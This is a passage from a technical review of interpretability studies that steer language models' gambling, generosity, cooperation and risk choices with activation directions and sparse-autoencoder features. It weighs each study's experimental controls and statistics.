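Editing layer 22 alone had not changed the bet, so the researchers searched for layers where editing worked better. They slid a six-layer window through Gemma's 42 layers and chose layers 16 to 21. For Llama on the slot-machine task, they compared four windows and chose layers 14 to 19. Picking the window with the largest effect tends to exaggerate that effect, so for Llama they measured it again on a fresh sample. The search appears to have used directions built from behaviour, which would favour them over the readout direction. However, the readout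 direction also failed at layer 22, where it came from.

At each layer in the window, the edit is

h′ = h + a s d

where a is the dose, from −3 to 3, and s is 3% of the median length of the state at that layer. A dose of 3 therefore adds 9% of the typical length at every layer. The researchers applied the edit to all tokens of the prompt and to every token the model wrote. Because each layer passes its state on to the next, the six additions accumulate. If they all pointed the same way and the layers in between left them alone, they would add up to 54% of the state's length, which is a large push.

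The researchers matched the random directions to this length at each layer, but these may still be too weak a control. If the researchers drew a new random vector for each layer, the six vectors would be nearly at right angles to one another and would add up to only about 22% of the state's length, so the comparison would favour the behaviour-built direction. The comparison is fair if they used similar random vectors across the window.

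Each dose had 200 trials. A trial starts from a fixed point in a recorded game, between rounds 2 and 6, and uses a fixed random seed. Trial 17 at dose 3 thus has the same prompt and the same random numbers as trial 17 at dose 0, and the dose is the only difference between them. To score a direction, Lee and colleagues fitted a straight line to the bet ratio against the dose and compared its slope with those of the random directions:

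z = (slope − average random slope) / standard deviation of the random slopes

In the paper, a direction counted as causal only if adding it raised the bet ratio by more than adding random directions did, and removing it lowered the ratio.

### What moved the bet

| Model | Direction | Slope per unit of dose | z | Change in bet ratio after removal | p for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Behaviour-built | +0.046 | 4.42 | −0.037 | 0.0000004 |
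| Gemma | Readout | +0.008 | 0.76 | −0.003 | 0.44 |
| Gemma | Balance | +0.007 | 0.65 | +0.046 | 0.000004 |
| Llama | Behaviour-built | rises with dose | 3.97 (dose 3 only) | −0.052 | 0.012 |
| Llama | Readout | within random range | – | −0.019 | 0.76 |
| Llama | Balance | within random range | – | −0.006 | 0.75 |

On Gemma, raising the dose of the behaviour-built direction from 0 to 3 adds about 14 percentage points to the share of the balance the model stakes, based on the slope. Removing the direction cut Gemma's mean bet ratio from 0.066 to 0.028. Among the paired trials that changed, the ratio fell in 62 and rose in 17. On Llama, removal cut the mean ratio from 0.211 to 0.159, with the ratio falling in 46 trials and rising in 24. Removing half of the direction cut Llama's mean ratio by half as much, to 0.185. On Gemma, removing half cut it to 0.026, about the same as full removal.

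The evidence is stronger for Gemma than for Llama. The researchers compared Gemma's slope with 20 random directions but Llama's with only five, which is too few to estimate the spread of random effects well. If those effects follow a bell curve, a z of 3.97 based on five directions would occur by chance about 2% of the time, compared with less than 0.01% if the spread were known exactly.

Random directions also have a sizeable effect on the bet ratio. The slopes and z scores for Gemma imply a standard deviation of about 0.010 per unit of dose among these directions. At dose 3, a typical random direction shifts the bet ratio by about 0.03 up or down, nearly half of the unedited ratio. A readout direction with a true slope of 0.015, a third of the behaviour-built direction's, would not have been distinguishable from the random directions, so the experiment excludes a strong effect of the readout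 direction more firmly than a weak one.

The mean bet ratio combines two decisions, whether to bet and how much. Gemma's average after removal was 0.028, which is below the smallest bet of $5, or 0.05 of a $100 balance. The average almost certainly counts decisions to stop as bets of zero, so much of the effect may come from Gemma stopping more often. The distinction matters because bankruptcy in these games depends heavily on continuing to play.

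Removing the balance direction raised Gemma's bets, although adding it did little. Lee and colleagues conclude that the part of the state that tracks the balance holds betting down. But removal sets the state's component along the direction to zero, which is not the same as a neutral balance and may be far from any value that occurs in play. The larger that component normally is, the more removal changes the state, so removing different directions can change it by very different amounts. The same caution applies to the behaviour-built direction, whose removal the researchers compared with unedited play and not with an equally large random edit.

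Strong doses also damaged the replies. The researchers used a dose on the slot machine only if at least 80% of Gemma's replies, or 50% of Llama's, contained a readable wager. The minimum for the other two games was 45%. Up to half of Llama's slot-machine replies at a given dose could therefore be missing from the average. If an edit garbles cautious replies more often than bold ones, the remaining wagers will look bolder even if no individual bet has changed.

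### Editing layer 22 alone

The earlier tests at layer 22 used Gemma's slot machine and single decisions. To show how large an effect might be possible, Lee and colleagues first measured the goal instruction's effect without any edit. The instruction raised the average bet ratio from 0.051 to 0.216 and cut the share of trials in which Gemma stopped from 64% to 6%.

Adding the readout direction at six doses had almost no effect on the bet, with a correlation of 0.013 between dose and bet. A betting-aggression direction and a loss-chasing direction, both from layer 8, also had no effect. Swapping in the goal prompt for a single decision raised the bankruptcy rate from 10.0% to 12.0%, about the same as a random control (12.5%). One decision may be too few to affect the bankruptcy rate, since bankruptcy usually takes a long run of bets.

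Activation patching gave the most surprising null result. The researchers copied layer 22's output from a run with the goal prompt into a run without it, either at the last token, at all tokens in the ending the two prompts share, or at all positions. The bet ratios were 0.068, 0.079 and 0.081, respectively. None was distinguishable from the unedited run's 0.051, and all were far below 0.216.

The layers after 22 use only layer 22's output, so a complete copy of that output should reproduce the effect of the goal prompt. There are two likely reasons why this copy didn't. The prompts differ in length, so the goal instruction's tokens have no matching positions in the other run. And if the patch covered only the prompt, as the names of the three variants suggest, every token generated afterwards would still draw on the no-goal prompt in the first 22 layers. The model may need continued access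 to the instruction while it generates its answer. The result therefore shows only that this copy was not enough to change the bet, and layer 22 may still carry information about the goal.

### Different prompts and past losses

The behaviour-built direction came from rounds without the goal instruction, but on Gemma it had more effect when the instruction was present. Lee and colleagues repeated the dose experiment on the same game states with three versions of the prompt. The slope was 0.036 with the original prompt, 0.047 with the goal instruction added and 0.022 with an instruction to maximise reward added. The 95% intervals for both differences from the original prompt exclude zero. Counting unreadable replies as decisions to stop barely changed the contrast between the two instructions.

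The goal instruction may make Gemma more sensitive to whatever the direction encodes. A simpler explanation is that the instruction makes Gemma less likely to stop. A model that would mostly stop anyway may need strong steering before its average bet rises at all, whereas one already inclined to play responds to weak steering.

Llama showed no such pattern. Its slope was lower with the goal instruction than with the reward instruction, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero after the researchers excluded the strongest dose, which made many replies unreadable, and any remaining unreadable replies. In a separate run on Gemma, the same direction had a somewhat stronger effect after a loss than after a win (the slope was 0.012 higher).

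### Moving directions between games

If the behaviour-built direction represented risk-taking in general, it should raise risk in other games too. Lee and colleagues tested this on Gemma with four directions: one for the size of slot-machine bets, one for risky choices in the investment game, one for spinning the mystery wheel, and a shared direction extracted from those three. Before adding each direction in all three games, they predicted the sign of every effect from the angles between the directions. They marked two of the 12 combinations as low-confidence because their directions were nearly at right angles, and required eight of the other ten to have the predicted sign.

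| Direction added | Slot machine, bet ratio | Investment choice, risky choices | Mystery wheel, spins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-machine betting | predicted +, z = 6.0 | predicted −, z = −2.2 | predicted +, z = 3.4 (low confidence) |
| Investment risk | predicted −, z = −2.9 | predicted +, z = 3.3 | predicted +, z = 0.26 |
| Wheel spinning | predicted +, z = 4.2 (low confidence) | predicted +, z = 3.0 | predicted +, z = 0.32 |
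| Shared | predicted −, z = −3.7 | predicted +, z = 3.5 | predicted +, z = −0.34 |

Seven of the ten passed, one fewer than required. All three failures involved the mystery wheel, where Gemma already spins in 82% of rounds, and the researchers attribute the failures to this ceiling. The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because negative doses could still have reduced spinning, and the slot-machine direction did change the spin rate. Each z score is also based on only three random directions, so a value of 2.2 would occur by chance about one time in five.

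The successful predictions don't support a general risk direction either. The push that made Gemma bet more on the slot machine made it take fewer risky options in the investment game, and the investment-risk direction lowered its slot-machine bets. The researchers had predicted both reversals, so the geometry of the directions predicts their effects fairly well. But no single push raised risk in both games, apart from the low-confidence effect of the wheel direction on the slot machine.

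The numbering of the investment menu may explain the reversal. Gemma's menu lists the riskiest gamble as option 1 and the safe exit as option 4. A direction that simply favours larger numbers would raise slot-machine bets and also shift investment choices towards safety. Reversing the order of the menu would test this conjecture. If the effect on investment choices changed sign, the direction would have more to do with numbers than with risk.

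On Llama, the slot-machine direction raised slot-machine betting by 0.113 across the range of doses. The directions for the investment game and the mystery wheel moved behaviour in their own games the wrong way. The claim that a direction built from behaviour controls betting in both models therefore holds for the slot machine, but not across Llama's other games.

### Why reading and steering can diverge

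A formula that detects a difference well has to cancel out unrelated variation, which can tilt the formula away from the difference itself. Suppose a state has two numbers, and bold rounds raise the first by 1 on average but leave the second unchanged, so the difference between the averages is (1, 0). Both numbers also fluctuate for other reasons, with a correlation of 0.9. The best detector subtracts 0.9 times the second number from the first, because this cancels most of the shared fluctuation. Scaled to length one, its direction is (0.74, −0.67). Adding that direction to the state raises the first number by 0.74 but also lowers the second by 0.67, which bold rounds don't do.

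Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined the range between these two extremes. They used the family

d(λ) ∝ (C + λI)⁻¹ Δ

where Δ is the difference between the average states of two groups, C describes how the states vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects fully for the variation within groups. A very large λ leaves only Δ. They applied each direction to truthfulness and sentiment in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and adjusted the strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

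The best readout reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 in all six combinations of model and concept, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in averages. The best steering direction was closer to the difference in averages. For truthfulness, the best readout had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in averages, but for sentiment it steered about as well. The researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths, and in 59 of 60 cases the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference in averages as the best readout was.

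The pattern has exceptions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the pattern for deception and high-stakes situations but the reverse for a third behaviour. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions in Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in averages separated the cases best but steered poorly and produced refusals and repetition. An average of four regression readouts steered better.

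In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) also found that a direction built from a difference in averages did not control wagers. They subtracted Gemma 3 4B's average state for open gains and losses from its average state for settled ones. In held-out matched pairs, the settled version scored higher on this direction 91% of the time. But when they added the direction at four positive strengths and one negative strength, the median change in the wager was zero each time. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 Swiss francs, on a scale that ran to 1,000, at every strength, including the negative one. About a quarter of the 648 prompts dropped out of each comparison, mostly because the replies could not be scored.

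The groups in that experiment differed in what the prompt described, whereas Lee and colleagues grouped rounds by how boldly the model went on to bet. Their direction could capture anything in the model's internal state that precedes a large bet, even if nobody can name it. Walsh and Barkett also made a much narrower intervention, editing only the last token at one layer, so the choice of groups may not explain the difference in results.

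### Why the sparse direction failed

For comparison, Lee and colleagues in the gambling paper also fitted a ridge regression to the same target using the raw state instead of the 200 SAE features. They added the resulting direction in the same six-layer window at the same doses. The mean bet ratio rose from 0.034 at dose −2 to 0.206 at dose 3, with a slope of 0.033. They discarded dose −3 because too few replies were readable.

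The researchers did not run random directions for comparison in this test. If the spread of random slopes from the main Gemma experiment applies here, a slope of 0.033 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the random average. By this rough estimate, a random direction would be unlikely to produce such a slope.

A readout direction from the raw state worked in the same window of layers, so the window can't explain why the sparse readout failed. Those layers also contained risk information, since readouts that the researchers fitted at each one predicted slot-machine betting aggression with an R² of 0.105 to 0.143 on Gemma and 0.115 to 0.121 on Llama. Both directions came from ridge regressions, so the method alone can't explain the failure. The general tension between detection and steering may weaken both directions, but it doesn't explain why only one failed.

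Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the sparse-feature fit, but this leaves several possible causes that their experiments don't separate. The explanations below are inferences from the method and from other work on SAEs.

The selection of features may be at fault. The procedure chose the 200 features for how well they tracked the bet, without testing whether they affected it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled features from every layer of Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the model typically responded to particular input tokens but did little to promote the corresponding tokens in the output. Gemma's editing window is in that half, between 38% and 50% of the way through the model. This evidence is indirect, because a feature can influence the bet through later layers without promoting any particular word.

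Another candidate is the reconstruction error e, the part of the state that the dictionary leaves out. A regression on the raw state can use information in e, but one on the features cannot. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the state could predict between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The dictionaries therefore miss systematic structure, some of which could matter for the bet. This explanation would fit the finding that the raw state improved on the detailed game log more reliably than the features did.

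The way the readout becomes a vector could also cause trouble. The readout uses activations that the encoder computes, but the edit adds directions from the decoder. Ignoring the threshold at zero, adding a multiple k of r changes the activation of feature j by

k (w₁ Wⱼ·d₁ + w₂ Wⱼ·d₂ + … + w₂₀₀ Wⱼ·d₂₀₀)

where Wⱼ is the encoder's row for feature j. If the directions were all at right angles and each matched its own encoder row, every feature would change in proportion to its own weight. In a crowded dictionary they overlap, so the edit also changes features that the readout gave no weight, and it may hardly change some that it weighted heavily.

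Overlap can also make much of the sum cancel when two features have similar directions but weights of opposite sign. Scaling the sum back to length one then enlarges what remains, which may have little to do with betting. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes a related distortion, in which a steering vector pushed against one feature but the SAE instead showed a positive activation on another feature that pointed roughly the opposite way.

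Lee and colleagues do not report whether adding r raises the readout's own prediction, which would be a basic check. If it didn't, the edit failed to produce the state that the readout associates with bold betting, and the flat bets would be little evidence about whether that state affects betting. If the prediction rose while the bets stayed flat, there would be much stronger evidence of a real gap between reading and steering.

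The behaviour-built direction itself offers a more informative test. Because the state is exactly the sum of its features, a constant and the error, the difference between average states splits in the same way:

d ∝ Δz₁d₁ + Δz₂d₂ + … + Δzₘdₘ + Δe

Here Δzᵢ is the difference in feature i's average activation between bold and cautious rounds, and Δe is the corresponding difference in the error. A researcher could separately add the part from the 200 selected features, the part from all other features, and the error part. If the 200 features moved the bet with these coefficients, the regression weights would be at fault. If only the error part moved the bet, the dictionary would be failing to capture what moves it.

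Even if r clearly failed to steer the bets, that would rule out only one weighted sum of the 200 features. Some of the features might raise the bet while others lower it, and the same feature can have different effects in different rounds. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when individual features were removed from Gemma-2-2B across many contexts, few changed the model's output in a consistent direction. Adding a fixed vector in every round would miss an effect that depends on the context.

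Features chosen by correlation can steer other tasks. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) took the feature from each layer of Gemma-2-2B whose activity correlated most strongly with success, and added it at its average activation in successful answers. The model's score for refusing harmful requests rose from 46.6% to 73.8%. *CorrSteer* chose features by their activity during the model's own answers and used average activations as strengths, whereas the gambling readout used the state at the moment of decision and regression weights. The first version of the gambling study, which reported features that control betting, also made a different edit, replacing feature values with those from safe or bankrupt games. The failure of the readout direction therefore doesn't refute either result.

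## Steering generosity, trust and cooperation in economic games

In their altruism study (latest version October 2026), Zhang and colleagues used sparse-autoencoder features to change the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model whose bets the sparse readout direction did not change. A vector built from several hundred features pushed Llama towards splitting $100 equally or towards keeping all of it. The same vector changed how much Llama entrusted to another player, a choice that involves some risk.

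### Measuring a gift from one token

In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish player would give nothing, but people give about 28% on average. The prompt requires Llama to reply with only a whole number, the amount it gives away. Llama's vocabulary has a single token for each number up to 999, so the first token of its reply is the full amount.

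Zhang and colleagues run each prompt once and record the ten most probable next tokens. They discard any that are not numbers between 0 and 100 and average the rest, weighted by probability. If Llama gave "50" a probability of 0.6, "0" a probability of 0.2 and a non-numeric word the remaining 0.2, its average gift would be (0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.8 = $37.50. This measure has no sampling noise, so it can detect small shifts. But it covers only answers given immediately, and a model may choose differently if it reasons in writing first.

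Llama gave away 49.1% when prompted as a "generous" decision maker, 22.1% as a "selfish" one, and 46.4% with no adjective. "Generous" thus raised giving by only 2.7 points from the neutral figure, while "selfish" lowered it by 24.3. Features that distinguish the two prompts of this minimal pair may therefore have more to do with selfishness than with generosity.

### Choosing 2,048 features

At each layer, the researchers subtracted Llama's state under the selfish prompt from its state under the generous one, both at the prompt's last token:

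δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

They then gave each feature an attribution score, the projection of this difference on the feature's direction, which has length one:

Aᵢ = δ · dᵢ

A positive score means that the feature points the way the state moves when "selfish" becomes "generous". The score is not the same as the change in the feature's activation, Δzᵢ. Since δ is itself a sum over features plus a change in the reconstruction error,

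Aᵢ = Δzᵢ + Σ Δzⱼ (dⱼ · dᵢ) + Δe · dᵢ

where the sum covers all features other than i. A feature that is equally active under both prompts can score highly because its direction resembles those of features that do change. It would pass the selection but contribute nothing to the later edits, which use Δzᵢ.

To avoid features tied to one wording, Zhang and colleagues wrote eight more prompt pairs. Some change the sum to $20, $70 or $128. Others replace "selfish" with "egoistic" or "generous" with "prosocial", or describe the gift as an allocation or a payment received. A feature qualified only if it was active in at least one prompt of every pair and its score had the same sign in all nine. The researchers ranked the qualifying features by average absolute score and kept the top 2,048. These are most common in the middle layers, peaking around layer 20.

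The screen cannot remove features that respond to something all nine pairs share. Every pair describes Llama as a particular kind of decision maker, and in every pair a larger number means a larger gift. Some of the remaining features may therefore respond to the description or to larger numbers, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Patching the features

Before testing the features, the researchers sorted them by the kind of task in which they are active. They used 90 questions that call for quick association, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, and 90 that need several steps of reasoning, such as arithmetic problems. For each feature they computed

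D = (n₂ − n₁) / (n₂ + n₁)

where n₁ and n₂ count the association and reasoning questions on which it is active. They called the 327 features with the lowest scores "System 1" and the 328 with the highest "System 2", after psychologists' terms for intuitive and deliberate thinking. The names describe only where the features are active. The other 1,393 remained unclassified.

Under the generous prompt, replacing the System 2 features' activations with their values from the selfish run lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. The same swap lowered it by 1.0 point for the System 1 features and by 0.6 points for an equal number of randomly chosen unclassified features. The average gifts under the two prompts differ by 27 points, so the System 2 features account for a little under two-fifths of the gap. Swapping both classified groups together had nearly the same effect as swapping all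 2,048 features. Swapping activations from the generous run into the selfish run raised giving in a similar pattern.

The random control is demanding in one respect, because its features also came from the 2,048 candidates. The result therefore rules out the possibility that any few hundred candidates would have the same effect. However, the researchers matched the sets by number of features, and patching one set may change the model's state more than patching another. If the System 2 features change more between the prompts, patching them is a larger edit. They are also relatively common in layers 21 to 26, which are nearer the output than layers 13 to 20, where the System 1 features are more common. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that deliberation itself drives Llama's giving.

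Some of the features that change how much a model gives may simply make a particular answer more probable, whatever the reason for that answer. Zhang and colleagues found that patching features associated with strategy changed giving substantially, while patching those associated with sentiment had little effect. But their keywords for strategy include "0", "40", "50" and "60" as well as "keep" and "fair". One feature in layer 30 promotes "0" and "zero", and one in layer 22 promotes "split" and "50".

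### Steering without a persona

For the neutral prompt, the researchers used the steering vector built from activation differences, which they added to the state at each layer:

f = a Σ Δzᵢ dᵢ

The sum is over the System 1 and System 2 features of that layer, and a is the dose. Giving increased steadily across doses of −3, −1, 1 and 3, approaching nothing at the negative end and an equal split at the positive end.

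A dose of 1 may exceed the natural strength because the vector adds the full difference at every layer, on top of any change that additions at earlier layers have already caused. A patch instead sets a feature to a given value, regardless of what happened in earlier layers.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the same vector, without refitting it, to other tasks.

| Task | Number that Llama states | Effect of a positive dose |
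|---|---|---|
| Dictator Game, gift multiplied by 0.25 or 4 | Amount given up | Rises |
| Ultimatum Game, proposer | Amount offered | Rises |
| Ultimatum Game, responder | Smallest offer it would accept | Rises |
| Public Goods Game | Contribution from $20 | Rises |
| Trust Game | Amount sent from $100 | Rises from 16.4% to 43.2% |
| Saving task | Amount invested for a year | Curves only |
| Risk task | Amount placed in a risky asset | Curves only |

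In the Ultimatum Game, neither player gets anything if the responder rejects the proposer's offer. The responders' higher demands fit a preference for equal shares better than they fit altruism, since demanding more is not generous.

The Trust Game is the closest of the social games to a gamble. Whatever the investor sends triples on the way to the other player, who may return some of it. If the investor sends x and the other player returns a fraction q of what arrives, the investor ends with

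100 − x + 3qx

Sending money is profitable only if q is above one-third, and the prompt contains no information about q. A dose of 1 raised the average investment from 16.4% of the endowment to 43.2%, and a dose of −1 lowered it to 2.8%. A higher investment could reflect more tolerance of risk, more optimism about q, or more concern for the other player, who gains from the transfer even if they return nothing.

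In the Ultimatum Game, a larger offer is safer for the proposer because the responder is less likely to reject it, whereas a larger transfer in the Trust Game is riskier. Positive steering raised both, which a general push towards risk would not easily do.

### The risk and time tasks

Zhang and colleagues also included a direct test of risk preference, because generosity and attitudes to risk are correlated in people. Llama divides $100 between money it keeps for certain and a risky asset. An investment of x in the asset returns 2x or nothing, with equal probability. Llama's expected final holding is

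(100 − x) + ½ × 2x = 100

for every x, while the standard deviation is x. The choice therefore isolates tolerance of variance, unlike the slot machine, where a larger bet also means a larger expected loss. In the saving task, Llama divides $100 between today and an investment that returns 1.1 times the amount after one year.

The researchers applied the vector at doses of 1 and −1 and plotted the distributions of answers. They give no averages for either task and do not say whether or in which direction the choices shifted. Their conclusions about transfer concern the social games. The risk-preference measure is well designed, but the study gives no numerical evidence that the generosity vector changes risk preference.

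As a placebo test, they steered Llama on three puzzles with numerical answers: the price of a ball (correct answer 1), the time 100 machines need to make 100 widgets (5), and the day on which lily pads cover half a lake (7). Steering made a negligible difference, which counts against the idea that the vector distorts every number Llama writes.

But a puzzle, unlike an allocation, has a right answer, and Llama may be too confident in its reply for moderate steering to have a visible effect. Also, in all the social games, the more generous or more equal choice is the larger number. A stricter test would have Llama state how much it keeps. A positive dose should lower that number if the vector encodes generosity and raise it if the vector encodes a preference for large numbers. A push towards the token "50" can't explain all the results, since contributions also rose in the Public Goods Game,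 where the endowment was only $20.

The steering tests on Llama's allocations also lack a random-direction control, so it is unclear how much of the 26.8-point rise in trust any vector of the same length would produce. The control matters because random edits noticeably changed Gemma's bets in the gambling study.

### A recreated instruction

The generous and selfish prompts differ in an instruction, so the features that separate them may represent that instruction. Copying the features into another run would then have much the same effect as adding the word "selfish" to its prompt. This would explain why the vector transfers so well, because telling a model to be selfish is likely to affect any game with a second player.

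On this reading, the experiments show how Llama follows a persona but do little to explain why it gives away 46.4% without one. Removing the selected features under the neutral prompt would show whether Llama's ordinary giving depends on them. The researchers could also group neutral games by how much Llama gave, as Lee and colleagues grouped rounds by how boldly the model bet.

### Why the betting readout failed where this vector worked

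The altruism vector is more like the behaviour-built direction, which worked on betting, than the readout direction, which failed. Both the altruism vector and the behaviour-built direction come from subtracting one state from another, so the altruism vector's coefficients are differences in activation, not regression weights. However, Zhang and colleagues kept only the part of the difference that lies in their selected features.

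Regression weights therefore gain some support as the explanation for the failed readout. The altruism vector leaves out the reconstruction error and still changes choices, so features alone can be enough for steering in at least one task. However, OpenSAE has eight times as many features per layer of Llama as the Llama Scope dictionary used for betting, and it may capture more of the relevant information.

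The contrast was also stronger for giving than for betting. Changing one adjective changed giving by 27 points, so the two states had to differ in something that affects the answer. The betting readout relied on the variation between rounds of ordinary play.

The edits also differ in reach. Zhang and colleagues edited features throughout the layers between the first and the last, while Lee and colleagues edited six. The altruism study measures one token, immediately after the edit, whereas a betting reply is a longer text in which the model may stop, name a wager or write something unreadable. Llama's gift is complete after that one token, so there is no later text in which the original prompt could override the edit, as may have happened when patching layer 22 failed to change Gemma's bets.

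Finally, the altruism vector has not been compared with random directions or put through a removal test, both of which were requirements in the gambling paper. The two studies' methods could be compared directly by swapping their tasks. The betting task would then use activation differences between a "cautious" and a "reckless" gambler, and the Dictator Game would use a regression readout of gift size.

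### Features and defection in a prisoner's dilemma

Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, steered with one feature at a time in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt presents the game as an investment. If both partners choose "project green" (cooperation), each earns $5, and if both choose "project blue" (defection), each earns $3. If they choose differently, the one who chose blue earns $7 and the other earns nothing.

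Chojnacki wrote out all 64 possible histories of three rounds, rather than playing whole games, and measured the probability that the next token was "blue". The models were Gemma-2B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Gemma-2B's dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 2,339 were active on at least one token of the prompt. Adding and subtracting each active feature for every history took almost 300,000 runs. The table gives the average probability of defection for some of the features with large effects.

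| Model | Feature | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | "Green" | 23% | 95% |
| Gemma-2B | "Blue" | 80% | 4% |
| Gemma-2B | "Sacrifice" | 22% | 69% |
| Gemma-2B | "Change" | 47% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 2B | "Environment" | 34% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | "Blue" | 81% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | "Environment" | 42% | 95% |

Without steering, the probability of defecting was about 55% for the two Gemma models and about 70% for Llama. Features for the colour words had some of the largest effects, which is expected because they promote the answer itself, and Chojnacki treats them as a sanity check. A feature for "trust", the concept that should matter most in this game, was not active on the prompt, and steering it in either direction left the probability between 47% and 50%.

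The cooperative option is called "green", so adding the concept of the environment may raise the probability of that word without making the model any more cooperative. This could explain why "environment" appears to be a surprising moral influence in two model families. Repeating the experiment with the colours swapped would show whether the word is responsible.

Chojnacki's headline result is that steering with a Llama feature for good and bad faith in negotiations lowers defection by 28 percentage points, measured as the gap between adding the feature and subtracting it. The defection rate is about 70% without steering, 47% with steering in one direction and 75% in the other. It is unclear which direction lowers defection, because the 47% is listed under adding the feature in the main text and under subtracting it in the appendix. The feature has a nearly steady effect as the dose changes,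 unlike "sacrifice".

Gemma-2B alone had 2,339 candidate features, so some with fitting names would have large effects by coincidence. Measuring two tokens adds another difficulty, because even slight steering with an unrelated feature could, as Chojnacki notes, push the probabilities of both "green" and "blue" towards zero. Chojnacki chose steering strengths at which the two together kept nearly all the probability. A shift in one round also may not carry over to a full game. In a preliminary experiment without steering, Mixtral 8x7B faced an opponent that always cooperated. It defected in about 20% of rounds in some games and about 80% in others, although the prompt was the same and the only difference was a little randomness in the choice of tokens.

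### Economic steering without a dictionary

Other groups have changed models' choices in similar games using steering directions found without an SAE. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, modified a model's internal representations in a dictator game. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes an altruism vector that increased how much a model gave in three games with up to $100 to share. A second model rated how altruistic the replies seemed, and subtracting the vector changed these ratings less, and less consistently, than adding it. At high steering strengths, the model's stated reasoning sometimes did not match its final choice, which a measure based only on the answer token would not detect.

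*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a direction for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with random directions, a control that both SAE studies lack. Fixing the model's internal state to a set value along the cooperation direction changed how it played. Disabling selected attention heads did not remove the tendency to cooperate, which suggests that the tendency is spread across the residual stream.

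Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do LLMs Want?* that most of the models they studied preferred to split money equally, and that these models' estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than people's in similar experiments. Control vectors, which are learned directions added to a model's internal state, moved the models towards maximising their own payoff more effectively than personas in the prompt did. The results were less consistent in a job search, in which the model accepts a wage offer or waits for another that may be better or worse. Waiting is a gamble, so the job search is more like betting than a one-off division of money is.

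## Steering risk preference in lotteries, forecasts and other decisions

Steering may change how a model talks about risk, how it judges risk, or what it chooses, and any of these can change without the others. For example, a steered model might call a motorcycle ride thrilling, rate it as less dangerous, or accept a gamble it had declined. Even without steering, a model's choices may not match its beliefs, as Zheng's *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes in models that give investment advice. Further training on positive or negative text changed how much risk the models took, even when the text had nothing to do with finance.

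In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tested the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B's statements, judgements and choices about risk. They did not use an SAE, so their results can serve as a baseline for methods that do.

### Mapping preferences with repeated choices

Zhu and colleagues collected 3,000 choices by showing the model two gambles at a time. Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100 and only the probabilities differed, so each one is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three certain payoffs. The gamble the model chose stayed for the next round, and a new random gamble replaced the other. The prompt showed the two in random order and included nothing about earlier rounds.

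They assume that the model swaps its current gamble z for a new gamble z′ with probability

A(z′, z) = π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

where π is the strength of the model's preference for a gamble. If π(z′) is three times π(z), the model switches 75% of the time. Under this rule, the sequence of chosen gambles eventually visits each region of the triangle in proportion to π. Counting the visits therefore gives a map of the model's preferences without assuming any particular theory of how it values money. The map for Gemma matched neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory, the two standard accounts of human choice under risk.

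To connect the map with the model's internal activity, the researchers asked the model for a one-word reaction to each gamble and recorded its state. They predicted π from that state with a Lasso regression, which penalises the total size of the weights and sets many to zero. The weights, scaled to length one, form the steering vector. Their sparsity doesn't make the vector easier to interpret, because the regression selects coordinates of the residual stream and not SAE features. The vector is a readout direction from the raw state, the kind that did move Gemma's slot-machine bets in the gambling study.

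The map reflects a preference for money as well as a preference for risk. Any player who likes money will favour gambles near the $100 corner, so the vector may partly encode how attractive an offer is.

Zhu and colleagues built two other vectors for comparison. For one, they asked the model for the most it would pay to play each gamble and ran the same regression on its answers. For the other, they subtracted the average state for words such as "safety" and "prudence" from the average state for words such as "risk" and "gamble". The vectors from choices and from prices should measure the same preference, but their correlation was −0.63 at layer 1 and reached 0.64 only at layer 41.

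### Four test gambles

The researchers tested the vectors on four choices from research on human decisions.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Gamble's expected value | Standard deviation | Usual human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 | $3,200 | $1,600 | Sure amount |
| 5% chance of $100 | $5 | $5 | $22 | Gamble |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | −$3,200 | $1,600 | Gamble |
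| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | −$5 | $22 | Sure loss |

In the two 5% choices, the options have the same expected value and differ only in variance. In the two 80% choices, the gamble's expected value is $200 higher than the sure option's for gains and $200 lower for losses. An edit that only made the model better at arithmetic would therefore push it toward the gamble for gains and toward the sure option for losses.

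Zhu and colleagues measured the model's probability of answering with the letter of the risky option, and defined

steerability = ¼ Σ (p₊(zᵢ) − p₋(zᵢ))

Here p₊(zᵢ) is the probability of taking gamble i with the vector added at strength 900, and p₋(zᵢ) is the probability with the vector subtracted at the same strength. The score is 0 if steering has no effect and 1 if the sign of the edit fully determines every choice.

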